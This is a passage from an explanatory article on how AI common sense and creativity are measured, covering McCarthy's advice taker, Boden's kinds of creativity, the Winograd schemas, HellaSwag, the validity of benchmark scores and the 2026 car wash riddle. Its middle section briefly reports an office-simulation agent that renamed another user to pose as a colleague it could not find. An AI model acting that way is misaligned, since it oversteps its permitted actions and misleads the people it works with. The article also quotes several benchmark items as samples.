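# Testing common sense, creativity and superintelligence in general AI systems

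## What is being measured, and why it counts towards general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches people across most cognitive tasks. A chess program can beat every human player but do nothing else, whereas an AGI could learn chess, plan a wedding and find an error in the caterer's invoice. Researchers haven't settled how to test for AGI, but they broadly agree that it would have to reason and make judgements under uncertainty, represent knowledge (including common sense), plan, learn, communicate in ordinary language, and combine these skills when a goal requires several at once. Some disciplines add other traits, usually including imagination (the ability to form new images and concepts) and autonomy.

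AI researchers have been interested in common sense and creativity since the field began. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden notes in *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) that the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth summer school, which many people treat as the birth of AI, listed creativity, invention and discovery among their aims. One of those organisers, John McCarthy, published a paper on common sense in 1959.

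Superintelligence takes the idea of general intelligence further. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all ...". A system that outperformed every mathematician but misread a shopping list would be superhuman at mathematics but not superintelligent. By Bostrom's definition, a superintelligence would have far more common sense and creativity than people do, provided that everyday life and invention count as domains of interest. Theorists have also proposed formal measures of superintelligence, and others have drawn up scorecards for AGI.

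### Common sense

The oldest definition of common sense for a program, in McCarthy's *Programs with Common Sense* (1959), is still one of the most exact. It says that a program has common sense if it works out for itself "a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences" of what people tell it and what it already knows. The paper described a program McCarthy had not yet built, the "advice taker", which would store sentences in formal logic and change its behaviour when someone told it something new.

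His worked example is a kind of reasoning that people do without noticing. A man sitting at his desk at home wants to be at the airport. The program's premises include at(I, desk), at(desk, home), at(car, home) and at(airport, county). They also include the rule that "at" is transitive (if the desk is at home and I am at the desk, I am at home), the facts that one can walk around the home and drive around the county, and the goal, want(at(I, airport)). From 17 such premises, the program deduces that walking will get the man to the car, that driving will then get him to the airport, and that he should now walk to the car.

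Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician in the audience, was scathing. In the published discussion of McCarthy's paper, he asked how a machine with countless millions of facts in memory would pick out the 17 that matter. He doubted that any program could sort the facts of the universe into relevant and irrelevant ones for any given problem, and he pointed out that the example ignored the time, the distance and the possibility of a taxi. McCarthy answered that he had meant the example to help in thinking about the kind of reasoning involved, and that the conceptual difficulties already arose at that small scale. Bar-Hillel's question still matters because common sense requires both knowing a great many facts and using the right one at the right moment.

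Understanding even a simple sentence can require knowledge that the sentence doesn't state. If someone sticks a pin into a carrot, pulls the pin out, and reports that "it had a hole", the grammar allows the hole to be in the pin, but no reader considers that. *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (Davis and Marcus, 2015) uses this example to explain why progress had been so slow. Presumably nobody stores a fact about pins and carrots in particular, so the knowledge must be more general, but it is hard to say how general. A rule that sharp objects make holes should cover nails in wood and staples in paper, but it also has to account for a pin in water, where the hole fills at once. The paper also describes a long tail, in which a few situations come up constantly and a vast number of others almost never do. People cope with the rare ones just as easily,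 and nearly everyone understands "moldy blueberry soda" the first time they see it. An AI system can therefore look promising because it does well on the common cases, then improve more and more slowly.

Together, these accounts describe common sense as the everyday, mostly unstated knowledge of objects, events and people that we assume others share, and the ability to use it.

In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began writing this knowledge down by hand in a project called Cyc. According to a history by Yuxi Liu, which Tsai quotes in *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), Cyc grew to about 30 million assertions and took $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work. Liu adds that the breakthrough Lenat repeatedly predicted never came.

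### Creativity

The standard definition of creativity in psychology requires originality and effectiveness, according to Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger, who traced its history in 2012. Others prefer "useful", "worthwhile" or "appropriate to the task" for the second requirement, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy documents, but nearly all of them want something beyond novelty. The definition excludes a random string of letters, which is new but worthless, and a bus timetable, which is useful but not original.

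Averaging originality and effectiveness can give a useless idea a respectable creativity score. If a judge gives an idea 10 out of 10 for originality and 0 for effectiveness, the average is 5. In *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, Kim and Runco propose a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the two ratings instead of adding them. With originality O, effectiveness E and a weight w between 0 and 1, such a mean has the form O^w × E^(1−w). An idea rated 0 for either originality or effectiveness then scores 0, whatever the weight. The weight can vary with the context, since a poem and a bridge presumably need different balances of originality and effectiveness.

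Researchers disagree about whether originality and effectiveness are enough for creativity. Runco (2023) argued that AI output can have both and still lack the authenticity and intentionality of human creativity. That may be right, but no test that looks only at the output could detect the difference. Boden considers whether a computer could "really" be creative a philosophical question without a clear answer, and asks what computers can produce, which is also what tests have to measure.

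Boden distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. A child who works out a textbook proof unaided has been creative in the first, psychological sense, even though thousands of people have found it before. The distinction is awkward to apply to a language model (an AI system trained to predict text, such as those behind chatbots). If the proof was in the training text, it is not clear that the proof was new to the model.

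Boden's best-known contribution is a division of creativity into three kinds:

- **Combinational** creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. William Harvey described the heart as a pump.
- **Exploratory** creativity finds new things within an accepted style or theory. Her example in an essay for the National Humanities Center, *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), is the street artist who draws new portraits every day in one manner and occasionally discovers a better way to catch the hint of a smile.
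- **Transformational** creativity changes the rules of the style, so that ideas become possible which nobody could have had under the old ones. If organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms, benzene cannot be a ring. Friedrich von Kekulé closed the string, and a whole branch of chemistry opened up.

The border between exploring and transforming is blurry, as Boden admits, because even a trivial change to a rule allows something that was impossible before.

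Boden also predicted that combining ideas would be the hardest kind of creativity for a machine, though most people would guess it is easy. A computer can pair up concepts endlessly, but recognising which pairs are worth having takes common sense, in the form of the everyday and cultural knowledge that adults build up over a lifetime. The best program she could cite, JAPE, searched a network of more than 30,000 word entries and produced riddles fit for a Christmas cracker (a depressed train is a "low-comotive"). She was writing before language models, which take in more text than anyone could read and have greatly increased the knowledge available to a machine. Her other requirement, judging which combinations have value, is still hard to score in tests of creativity.

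### Turning a capacity into a score

Davis and Marcus could not tell how much common sense Cyc had, because thirty years into the project nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what it contained or could do. They complained that the field had essentially no benchmarks for common sense. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Building one operationalises the capacity, which means replacing something abstract, such as common sense, with a procedure that yields a number. This makes systems easy to compare, but people can easily read too much into the number.

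Suppose a Kitchen Test has 100 questions about cooking and household objects, each with four possible answers, so blind guessing earns about 25 points. Model A scores 90, model B 75 and model C 60. A's higher score does not necessarily mean that it has the most common sense about kitchens.

A test has construct validity if it measures the capacity it is named after. One way to check is to delete the questions and show the models only the four answers. Suppose model A still picks the right answer 80 times out of 100. It cannot be reasoning about kitchens, because it has not seen the questions about them. Perhaps the correct answers are a little longer than the wrong ones. Most of A's score then reflects sensitivity to wording, so the test has poor construct validity.

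A score has criterion validity if it predicts performance on other tasks that need the same capacity. The Kitchen Test can be checked by having each model guide beginners, by text message, through 50 unfamiliar kitchen jobs. If A's beginners complete 45 jobs, B's 36 and C's 28, the test predicted the order correctly. If the figures are 30, 38 and 31, A's beginners completed the fewest jobs, and choosing A for its score would have been a mistake.

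A test can fail one check and pass the other. Model A might score well by exploiting the wording of the answers and also guide beginners best, because it is the strongest model at nearly everything. A grammar quiz might have predicted that result equally well. So a good prediction is not enough to show that the test measures common sense. Adding the test score also has to improve a prediction based on general ability alone.

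Gevers and Daelemans (2026) ran this check in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*. They tested 23 models on four widely used commonsense benchmarks and eight outside tasks that call for unstated knowledge, such as recognising sarcasm or an indirect request. Benchmark scores correlated mainly with scores on two of the eight tasks, one about characters who hold false beliefs and one about following physical changes through a sequence of events. None of the correlations remained statistically significant after the researchers controlled for model size, model family and results on tests unrelated to common sense. However, 23 models are few for so demanding an analysis, and these were fairly small by current standards, with at most 72 billion parameters. A separate analysis also found that commonsense scores improved predictions on some tasks for model families it had not been fitted to. Still, a high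 score on one of these benchmarks looks like weak grounds for expecting sensible behaviour in general.

As a test ages, it can also become contaminated, meaning that its items appear in a model's training data. If someone posts the Kitchen Test online with its answers and a developer collects the page as training data, the next model may score 95 by recalling the answers. McCarthy recognized the principle in 1959. He refused to give his program the fact that one can drive from his home to the airport because that "would be cheating". The program was supposed to derive this fact from knowledge that any competent traveller has.

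A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Once the leading models get 97, 98 and 98 on the Kitchen Test, a few mistakes in the answer key could account for the whole difference. Scores this high could result from real mastery, leaked answers, or questions that were too easy from the start, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

### Part of general intelligence, a by-product of it, or a separate ability

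Arguments about these capacities often slide between three claims that need different evidence.

The claim that common sense and creativity are part of general intelligence is largely a matter of definition. Boden calls creativity a feature of human intelligence in general, which people use whenever they make a witty remark. Anyone who accepts the usual list of requirements for AGI won't call a system an AGI if it lacks common sense. Test results can show that a particular system falls short of the definition but can't refute the definition itself.

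A different claim is that these capacities come with general intelligence, so a developer who makes a system more capable overall gets common sense without working on it specifically. This prediction could turn out false. Marcus and Davis, in *AI still lacks "common" sense, 70 years later*, an essay from about the end of 2024, describe it as the hypothesis that common sense will "emerge" in models trained on vast quantities of data. Testing it requires checking whether commonsense scores rise along with scores on other abilities. The overlap that Gevers and Daelemans found between commonsense scores and general capability fits the prediction, but it would also appear if the benchmarks were poor at isolating common sense.

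Marcus and Davis defend the remaining claim, that common sense is a separate ability that can lag behind others. They report that OpenAI's o1 model could write and run code for geometric calculations but made elementary mistakes about objects in space. They also cite an experiment in which AI agents did simulated office work. One agent could not find the colleague it needed on the company's chat system, so it renamed another user with that colleague's name.

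Such cases are good evidence that those models had a gap at the time, but weaker evidence that the gap is permanent. A collection of striking failures does not show how often the models failed, and developers have since replaced those models. Marcus and Davis would answer that developers can fix any single example but new ones keep appearing. That was true when they wrote, but it needs to be tested again with each generation of models.

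Common sense can be part of the definition of AGI and still lag behind other capabilities, just as a manufacturer can improve a car's engine faster than its brakes. The definition does not imply that the next very powerful system will have common sense. A system without it would not qualify as an AGI under that definition, but it could still be very powerful.

A program's creativity can also exceed its other abilities. Boden mentions a program that designed a three-dimensional silicon chip in the early 1980s. The design was patented, which required that it not be obvious to a specialist. Harold Cohen's drawing program AARON chose colour schemes that Cohen admitted he would not have had the courage to use. Both programs produced new and valuable work, but neither had anything close to general intelligence.

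## The Winograd schemas and the multiple-choice tests that followed

For most of the 2010s, the best-known test of common sense in machines was working out what a pronoun refers to. In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Grammar allows either reading in both sentences, so to choose between them the reader has to know that an object only fits inside something larger than itself.

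A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that are identical except for a word or two that changes what a pronoun refers to. It is named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, whose 1972 doctoral thesis contained the original example. In one version, the city councilmen refuse the demonstrators a permit because they "feared" violence, and "they" refers to the councilmen. In the other, "feared" is replaced by "advocated", and "they" refers to the demonstrators.

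### Why a pronoun seemed to demand common sense

Hector Levesque of the University of Toronto proposed in 2011 that a collection of such schemas could replace the Turing Test, in which a machine passes if a judge can't tell it from a person in a typed conversation. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern (2012) expanded on the proposal in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, arguing that conversation rewards deception because a machine has to invent a height and parents to answer ordinary personal questions. Programs in one competition relied on jokes, puns and canned small talk to get through their five-minute conversations. A program can't evade a Winograd schema this way because it must choose between two answers, and marking them takes no expertise.

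The design also prevents programs from scoring well with simple tricks, because the test uses only one sentence from each pair, picked at random. A program that always chooses the noun nearest to the pronoun, for example, gets the suitcase sentence right and the trophy sentence wrong. It is equally likely to be given either one, so over a long test it scores about 50%, the same as guessing. Any other trick that ignores the word that changes also scores about 50%.

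A program could still exploit that word. "Racecar" and "fast" often appear together in text, so if a racecar zoomed by a school bus because "it" was going fast, a program could work out what "it" was by counting how often the words appear together. Levesque and colleagues ruled out such schemas, and suggested replacing the racecar with a delivery truck. They also ruled out schemas in which only one noun can fit the changed word, such as one in which women stop taking pills because "they" were pregnant. They wanted schemas to be "Google-proof", meaning that no obvious statistical test on a large body of text would reliably give the answer.

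The answer also had to be obvious to an untrained adult. In "Frank was jealous when Bill said that he was the winner", the winner is Bill. But if "jealous" is changed to "pleased", either man could have won, so the pair can't be used.

Once these rules have removed the shortcuts, answering correctly should require common sense. The sentence about the permit doesn't mention that councils try to prevent violence or that a crowd might cause it, so a reader has to supply that knowledge and apply it. Levesque and colleagues called this thinking. They claimed only that a machine which answered correctly would be doing something that shows thinking when people do it, and made no claim about what goes on inside the machine. They expected the winning program to follow McCarthy's plan of writing knowledge down in logic and reasoning from it, but they left the challenge open to statistical methods and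 wrote "so be it" if those worked better.

### From guessing to 90% in three years

Good schemas turned out to be hard to write, as Kocijan, Davis and colleagues recall in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022). Davis wrote most of the collection in the summer of 2010, working an hour a day for a month at about three schemas an hour. Many promising sentences had no usable twin. Researchers usually report scores on a set of just 273 sentences.

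The only contest took place in July 2016 at IJCAI, an international AI conference. To be eligible for the $25,000 prize, a program had to score at least 90% in each of two rounds. The organisers saved the Winograd schemas for the second round. The first round had 60 pronoun questions, most of which came from published books and articles and had no twin sentence. In one, a donkey wishes that a wart on its leg would disappear, "and it did".

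*The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*, by the organisers Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, reported results for six systems from four teams. The best system answered 48% of the questions correctly, or 58% after the organisers fixed a punctuation fault in the input files. A press report in the AI Incident Database put the score for random guessing at 45% (some questions had more than two possible answers). No program qualified for the second round, so none was tested on actual Winograd schemas. *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016*, also by Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, reported that 21 volunteers gave the intended answer 91% of the time.

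Most of the entrants had built programs that reason from stored knowledge, but had stored only the facts needed for the published examples. Kocijan and colleagues describe a later experiment in which a reasoning program solved 84.2% of 285 sentences when a person prepared each sentence and supplied the background knowledge. The program solved fewer than half when software prepared the sentences. The hard part was picking out the right facts, an objection Bar-Hillel had raised with McCarthy in 1959.

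Language models avoided the problem, because nobody had to select facts for them. The simplest method replaces "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and takes whichever sentence the model rates as more probable. Later systems added training on pronoun questions. The scores on the 273 sentences rose quickly:

| Year | System | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Web search combined with hand-written rules | 57.1% |
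| 2018 | An early language model | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 70.7% |
| May 2019 | BERT, with extra training on pronoun questions | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, with extra training on WinoGrande | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, with no extra training on pronoun questions | 88.3% |

People scored 92.1% in one study and 96.5% in another. The 90.1% score comes from *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019), which introduced tens of thousands of new problems in the same style and used them for training.

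### The post-mortem

Davis and Morgenstern, who had helped propose the challenge, co-wrote *The Defeat* with others. *The Defeat* concludes that the challenge met two of its three aims. It was easy for people and easy to mark, but it was not an adequate test of common sense.

They argue, in part, that some of the sentences were never Google-proof. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house, and the owner has to get "it" repaired or removed. People write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees, so a program can find the answer from word counts. Other researchers found this kind of flaw in 37 of the 273 sentences. That is too few to explain the scores, because a program that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would reach only about 57%.

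The results of Elazar and colleagues (2021), whom the post-mortem cites at length, are more damaging. They blamed the apparent progress on lenient marking, on clues left in the sentences and on knowledge that had leaked in from the training data. When they changed the task, the training and the marking to correct for these, the scores of existing models dropped significantly. But they had studied models with special training on pronoun questions. GPT-3 had no such training and still reached 88.3%, and Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis doesn't cover systems of that kind. (The schemas had been on the web for years by then, so GPT-3 may have seen some of them.)

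Other teams checked whether models that chose the right noun could also identify the right explanation for their choice. When the post-mortem appeared, they seemed unable to. Charles Ortiz and others had suggested in 2013 that systems should have to explain their answers, but the designers saw no clear way to mark the explanations.

Kocijan and colleagues also pointed out that a machine may interpret the sentence about the demonstrators by a different method from people, who use their knowledge of councils and permits. The designers had assumed that a machine would have to use that knowledge too. Neither a correct answer nor an unfamiliar method is enough to show whether a system has common sense, so the evidence has to come from its behaviour on other tasks. According to the post-mortem, the language models of the time frequently gave nonsensical answers on such tasks.

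Critics warned the designers about their test from the start, though the designers rejected it only after machines had passed it and could easily be accused of moving the goalposts. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no progress on understanding. Two months later Ed Hovy told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student could probably solve it with the right resources. Vid Kocijan, the post-mortem's first author, was a graduate student when he built the BERT system that reached 72.5%.

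The post-mortem expresses doubt that any set of short questions of a single type can test common sense adequately. It suggests that systems should answer open questions about a long document, or carry out a new task from spoken or written instructions, though both would be much harder to mark.

### WinoGrande and its filter

Sakaguchi and colleagues drew a different lesson from the same rise in scores. They thought the format was sound but that human authors could not help leaving patterns in what they wrote, so an algorithm should find the patterns and remove them. They built WinoGrande in these steps:

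1. **Writing.** Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, wrote pairs of sentences about people or physical objects. Each pair had to include a word from a randomly assigned WikiHow article, which kept the workers from repeating the same few topics. The twins had to share at least 70% of their words. This produced 77,000 questions.
2. **Checking.** Three other workers tried each question. It survived if most of them chose the right answer, if they agreed that one option was clearly more plausible, and if the words next to the pronoun didn't give the answer away. About 53,000 questions passed.
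3. **Turning questions into numbers.** The researchers trained the language model RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions and then threw those away. They used the model to convert each of the other 47,000 into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures features of the text.
4. **Guessing from the numbers.** They trained 64 very simple classifiers, each on a different random sample of 10,000 embeddings, and had every classifier guess the answers to the questions outside its sample.
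5. **Deleting.** Each question received a score, equal to the number of correct guesses divided by the total number of guesses about it. Among the questions with a score of at least 0.75, the researchers deleted the 500 with the highest scores.
6. **Repeating.** They repeated steps 4 and 5 until a round turned up fewer than 500 questions to delete. This left 12,282.

The filter, called AFLITE, catches patterns that word counts miss. In one deleted question, a monkey plays happily with some balls and ignores some blocks "because he found them exciting". A program that has learned to match positive words with liked objects can answer this without using the rest of the sentence. A question that survived has Robert waking at 9:00 and Samuel at 6:00, "so he had less time to get ready for school". Neither waking time is positive or negative in itself, so this kind of matching doesn't help.

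In 2019, people scored 94.0% on the filtered test and RoBERTa, the best model, scored 79.1%. When the researchers gave RoBERTa only the words around the blank, its score fell to 50.0%, so the filter had worked against simple word association. But the filter's design also accounts for some of the difference between people and RoBERTa. The filter, AFLITE, removes questions that are easy to answer from RoBERTa's own embeddings, and it cannot distinguish a shortcut from a question that RoBERTa handles well for good reasons.

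AFLITE also damaged the original design by often deleting one sentence of a pair and keeping the other. Sakaguchi and colleagues estimated that about a third of the remaining questions had lost their twin, whereas Kocijan and colleagues counted 56%. Without the twin, a trick that ignores the key word is no longer guaranteed to fail half the time. The post-mortem also found questions that common sense cannot answer. In one, a waiter could not cover round tables with square tablecloths because the (tables or tablecloths) "were square".

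People's lead over machines didn't last. By 2021 a system called UNICORN, trained on WinoGrande and several other commonsense datasets, had reached 91.3%. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) lists scores for models without that special training, including 80.2% for the largest Llama 2 and 87.5% for GPT-4, both from 2023.

### HellaSwag, Social IQA and Physical IQA

Three other benchmarks from 2019 and 2020 were also multiple-choice but didn't ask about pronouns. In *HellaSwag* (2019), by Rowan Zellers and colleagues, a system reads the start of a scene and chooses among four endings. In one item, labeled "Shaving", a bearded man talks to the camera and makes faces. In the correct ending, he holds up a razor and begins to shave. In the others, he scrubs the floor, wipes somebody's face in a scene that then moves to a flute, or eats while standing on a ladder.

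The correct endings come from video descriptions and WikiHow articles. The original GPT, an early language model, generated the wrong ones, and a filter kept those that models rated as plausible but people found absurd. The designers wanted a test on which people would score about 95% and the best models of the day would score below 50%.

Social IQA covers motives, feelings and reactions, with three possible answers per question. An invented example is "Sam forgot his sister's birthday and drove two hours the next day to bring her a cake. Why did Sam do this?" The options might be to make up for forgetting, to test his car or to get rid of a cake. Physical IQA covers the use of objects, with two possible answers per question. An invented example is "How can you dry wet shoes overnight?", with the options of stuffing them with newspaper or wrapping them in cling film.

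HellaSwag became one of the most popular of these tests, and it has serious flaws even if one ignores the questions on which people disagree about the right answer. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, had the model Gemini 2.5 Flash inspect all 10,042 questions in the public validation set, and compared a sample of its verdicts with those of human annotators. The agreement was about as good as between one human and another. Among the findings:

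- 31% of the question texts and 24% of the correct answers had grammatical errors or typos.
- 69% of the questions had such errors in their wrong answers.
- 85% had a wrong answer with an utterly implausible construction. One recommends improving a car seat with "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats".
- 8% had more than one correct answer.

When the wrong answers are this bad, a model may not need the question. Chizhov and colleagues deleted the question text and showed the models only the endings, the same check that the imaginary Kitchen Test failed. On average, 68% of the models' choices stayed the same. Many of these unchanged choices were wrong, which counts against the idea that the models had simply memorised the answers. All ten models in one comparison got the same 18% of questions right without reading them. One small model, Llama 3.2 1B, also did better when the correct ending was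 the longest of the four (72%) than when it wasn't (59%).

The 68% figure doesn't mean that models ignore the question, though. When Qwen 2.5 32B, a mid-sized model from 2024, chose among all four endings, it scored 92% with the question and 70% without it. Seeing the question raised its score by 22 points, but even without it the model scored far above the 25% expected from guessing.

The same check on other benchmarks gave mixed results. These scores are for Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from 2025:

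| Benchmark | Guessing | With the question | Without the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25% | 79.2% | 64.6% |
| Physical IQA | 50% | 86.4% | 77.1% |
| Global PIQA (English part) | 50% | 84.6% | 79.7% |
| WinoGrande | 50% | 58.9% | 49.8% |

Global PIQA is a manually corrected, multilingual successor to Physical IQA. Its grammar is better, but models can still answer most of its items without seeing the question. Accuracy on a sound test should fall to chance when the question is removed. This happens only on WinoGrande, where the model tested had barely beaten chance even with the question.

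Some of the models' success without seeing the question may reflect common sense. Someone who reads only the two answers about wet shoes might prefer the newspaper because wrapping shoes in cling film is an odd thing to do. This explanation fits Physical IQA better than HellaSwag, where many of the wrong endings are badly written as well as implausible. Chizhov and colleagues accept that HellaSwag scores carry some information about how capable a model is, but deny that they isolate common sense.

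HellaSwag has been close to saturation since 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 scored about 95%, the level HellaSwag's designers expected of people. The frontier models of late 2026 are several generations newer. Because 8% of the questions have more than one correct answer, differences between models near the top could easily come from the answer key. WinoGrande has a little more room for improvement, since GPT-4 scored 87.5% and UNICORN 91.3%, both below the human 94%, but its faulty questions limit how much a higher score could show.

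Models that score well on the original questions also tend to do worse when the questions are reworded. *HellaSwag-Pro* (2025) tested 41 language models on 11,200 cases in English and Chinese, built from seven types of variation on HellaSwag-style questions, and described all of the models as "far from robust".

### Do the scores predict anything else?

A flawed test can still have criterion validity. Gevers and Daelemans checked all four of these benchmarks for it in August 2026, using 23 open-weight models (ones anyone can download and run) from six families: Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5, Mistral, Pythia and OPT.

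They also tested a repaired version of each benchmark. WinoWhat, by Gevers and colleagues, paraphrases every question in WinoGrande's validation set. GoldenSwag keeps about 1,500 of HellaSwag's 10,000 questions, and a filtered Social IQA keeps about 1,300 of 2,000. Physical IQA-RUP rewords the original questions. If flaws in the questions were the main problem, the repaired tests should have predicted behaviour better than the originals.

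For the behaviour itself, Gevers and Daelemans used eight outside tasks:

| Task | What the model has to work out | Items (approx.) | Did commonsense scores help to predict results for a new model family? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs | What a character wrongly believes | 192 | Yes, clearly |
| TRIP | How objects change over a series of events | 100 | Yes, clearly |
| Presupposition | What a statement takes for granted | 201 | Yes, modestly |
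| Implicature | What a speaker implies without saying it | 121 | On one of two measures |
| Indirect Requests | Whether a remark is really a request | 64 | On one of two measures |
| TimeDial | Which time expression fits a dialogue | 60 | Yes, on the one usable measure |
| CEI | What a speaker feels | 31 | No |
| SARC7 | What kind of sarcasm a remark contains | 100 | No |

None of the four repaired benchmarks was reliably better than the original at predicting the outside tasks, and three of them ranked the models in much the same order as before. The fourth, WinoWhat, changed the ranking for the worse. WinoGrande's correlation with False Beliefs was 0.88 and WinoWhat's was only 0.35, on a scale where 1 means that two tests rank the models identically and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. Cleaning up a benchmark may still be worthwhile for other reasons.

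Even the original benchmarks were a poor guide for choosing a model. The typical model moved about six places in a ranking of 23 between a commonsense benchmark and an outside task. Some correlations were negative, so models with higher commonsense scores tended to do worse at recognising what a speaker implied.

Even a correlation as high as 0.88 could have an uninteresting cause. Large language models tend to beat small ones at almost everything, so scores on two unrelated tests can rise together. Similarly, shoe size correlates with reading ability among schoolchildren because older children have bigger feet and read better. A fair comparison would test whether children with large feet *for their age* also read well for their age.

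Gevers and Daelemans therefore adjusted for each model's size, its family and its results on three control tests that have little to do with common sense. BLiMP tests grammar, MMLU-Redux supplied questions in college mathematics, abstract algebra and formal logic, and GPQA Diamond consists of difficult graduate-level questions. They used size, family and control results to predict how well each model would do on a commonsense benchmark and on an outside task, then checked whether models that did better than predicted on the benchmark also did better than predicted on the task.

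None of the correlations remained statistically significant after this adjustment. The control tests also predicted some outside tasks by themselves. Scores on mathematics and logic correlated with scores on False Beliefs, which suggests that general ability accounts for part of the 0.88. The correlation between HellaSwag and TRIP remained large but was not significant, which can easily happen with only 23 models. The study did not find a separate commonsense signal, but it doesn't rule one out.

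The researchers also checked whether adding the commonsense scores improved a prediction formula that used only model size and the control scores. They fitted each version to five of the families, used it to predict the results of the sixth, and repeated this until every family had been left out once. They measured success with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, about 0 for predictions no better than giving every model the average score, and negative for anything worse. Adding the commonsense scores raised R² from about −0.28 to 0.48 for accuracy on False Beliefs, and from 0.04 to 0.45 for TRIP. So the commonsense scores contained information that size and general ability lacked, at least for those two tasks. For emotions and sarcasm, the predictions were worse than using the average score, whichever scores the formula included.

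Gevers and Daelemans tentatively suggest that False Beliefs and TRIP came out best because they resemble the benchmarks. In both, a model picks the option that agrees with a described situation, whereas implied meanings and indirect requests depend more on context and on what the speaker is trying to do. If that is right, the benchmarks predict performance on tests similar to them. The benchmarks' names were also a poor guide to which tasks they predicted best. Overall, correlations were weaker when the benchmark matched the type of task (Social IQA with social tasks, Physical IQA with physical ones) than when it didn't.

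These results come from models released between 2022 and 2024, the largest of which are small compared with the frontier systems of late 2026. The study can't rule out that a stronger model might have a more general grasp of everyday situations that carries over from one task to another. Repeating the study with frontier models would be difficult, because a benchmark can't predict differences between models that all score near its ceiling. A repeat would need harder or newer questions, such as the trick questions that people began putting to the leading models in 2026.

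## The car wash question

In February 2026 a riddle about a car wash spread across social media. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the question to a post of 15 February in which four chat assistants all recommended walking. Sceptics took such answers as confirmation that AI isn't so intelligent after all, but IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* disputes that reading.

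Four days after the post, a company called Opper, which sells developers access to many AI models through one service, published a larger test. Opper put the question to 53 models with no other instructions, and each had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that 42 of them chose "walk" on the first try. Opper then asked every model ten more times. Only five chose "drive" every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and the older 2.0 Flash Lite). Another 15 got it right on some tries, and 33 never did.

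Most of the wrong answers cited the short distance of 50 metres and the fuel saved by walking. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it.

Many readers objected that people would fail too, so Opper had the survey company Rapidata put the question to 10,000 people, with the same two options. Of these, 71.5% chose "drive", fewer than Wunderlich had expected. He compares this with GPT-5, which was right 7 times out of 10, but the human figure is the share of people who were right on their only try, while GPT-5's is the share of its repeated tries that were right. Someone who has noticed that the car must come along will presumably notice it again if asked another time, whereas GPT-5 switched between answers to an identical question.

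Opper also sells tools for supplying models with extra context, which Wunderlich recommends as a remedy, so the company had a commercial interest in finding failures, but it published the data from every run.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Sonar, from the search company Perplexity, was one of the models that passed on the first try. It chose "drive", arguing that walking burns calories, replacing them takes food, and producing that food pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the ten repeats, Sonar gave much the same argument each time but concluded "walk".

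Sonar's mistake was easy to spot because Opper had asked for reasons. Most tests record only the choice, so a model that generally recommends driving could get full marks without taking into account that the car has to be at the car wash. Li and colleagues point out that the way to check for this is to remove the requirement. If the person is going to the car wash to buy a gift card, the car can stay at home. A model that based its original answer on the requirement will now recommend walking, while one that generally recommends driving will still do so.

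Li and colleagues therefore ask every question in two versions, much as the Winograd schemas came in pairs. In one pair, the only change is that a couch becomes a lamp. A couch is too heavy to carry by hand and a lamp isn't, so the better choice flips. Call the option that respects the hidden requirement the cautious option. Two numbers then describe a model:

- p_A is how often it chooses the cautious option when the requirement applies.
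- p_R is how often it still chooses the cautious option after the edit has removed the requirement.

The model's selectivity is the difference between them, S = p_A − p_R. S is 1 for a perfect model (p_A = 1, p_R = 0) and 0 for a model that always chooses the cautious option (p_A = p_R = 1). The model's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on the two versions, is (1 + S)/2. A model that is always cautious gets 0.5, the same as guessing.

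OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose the cautious option 92% of the time when the requirement applied and 31% of the time when it didn't. Its selectivity is 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61, and its balanced accuracy is (1 + 0.61)/2 = 0.805. On a test with only questions like the original, it would have scored 92%, about 11 points above its balanced accuracy.

That inflation equals half the difference between the two error rates, ½(p_R − (1 − p_A)). An ordinary test therefore overstates a model's performance when the model applies absent requirements more often than it misses real ones, and understates it when the model misses real ones more often.

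### Moving the car wash further away

Li and colleagues also measured how the distance and the hidden requirement combine. They gave seven open-weight models the question followed by the word "Final:" and compared the probabilities each model assigned to "walk" and "drive". The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, so it is positive when "walk" is more likely. They repeated this at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, then did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near.

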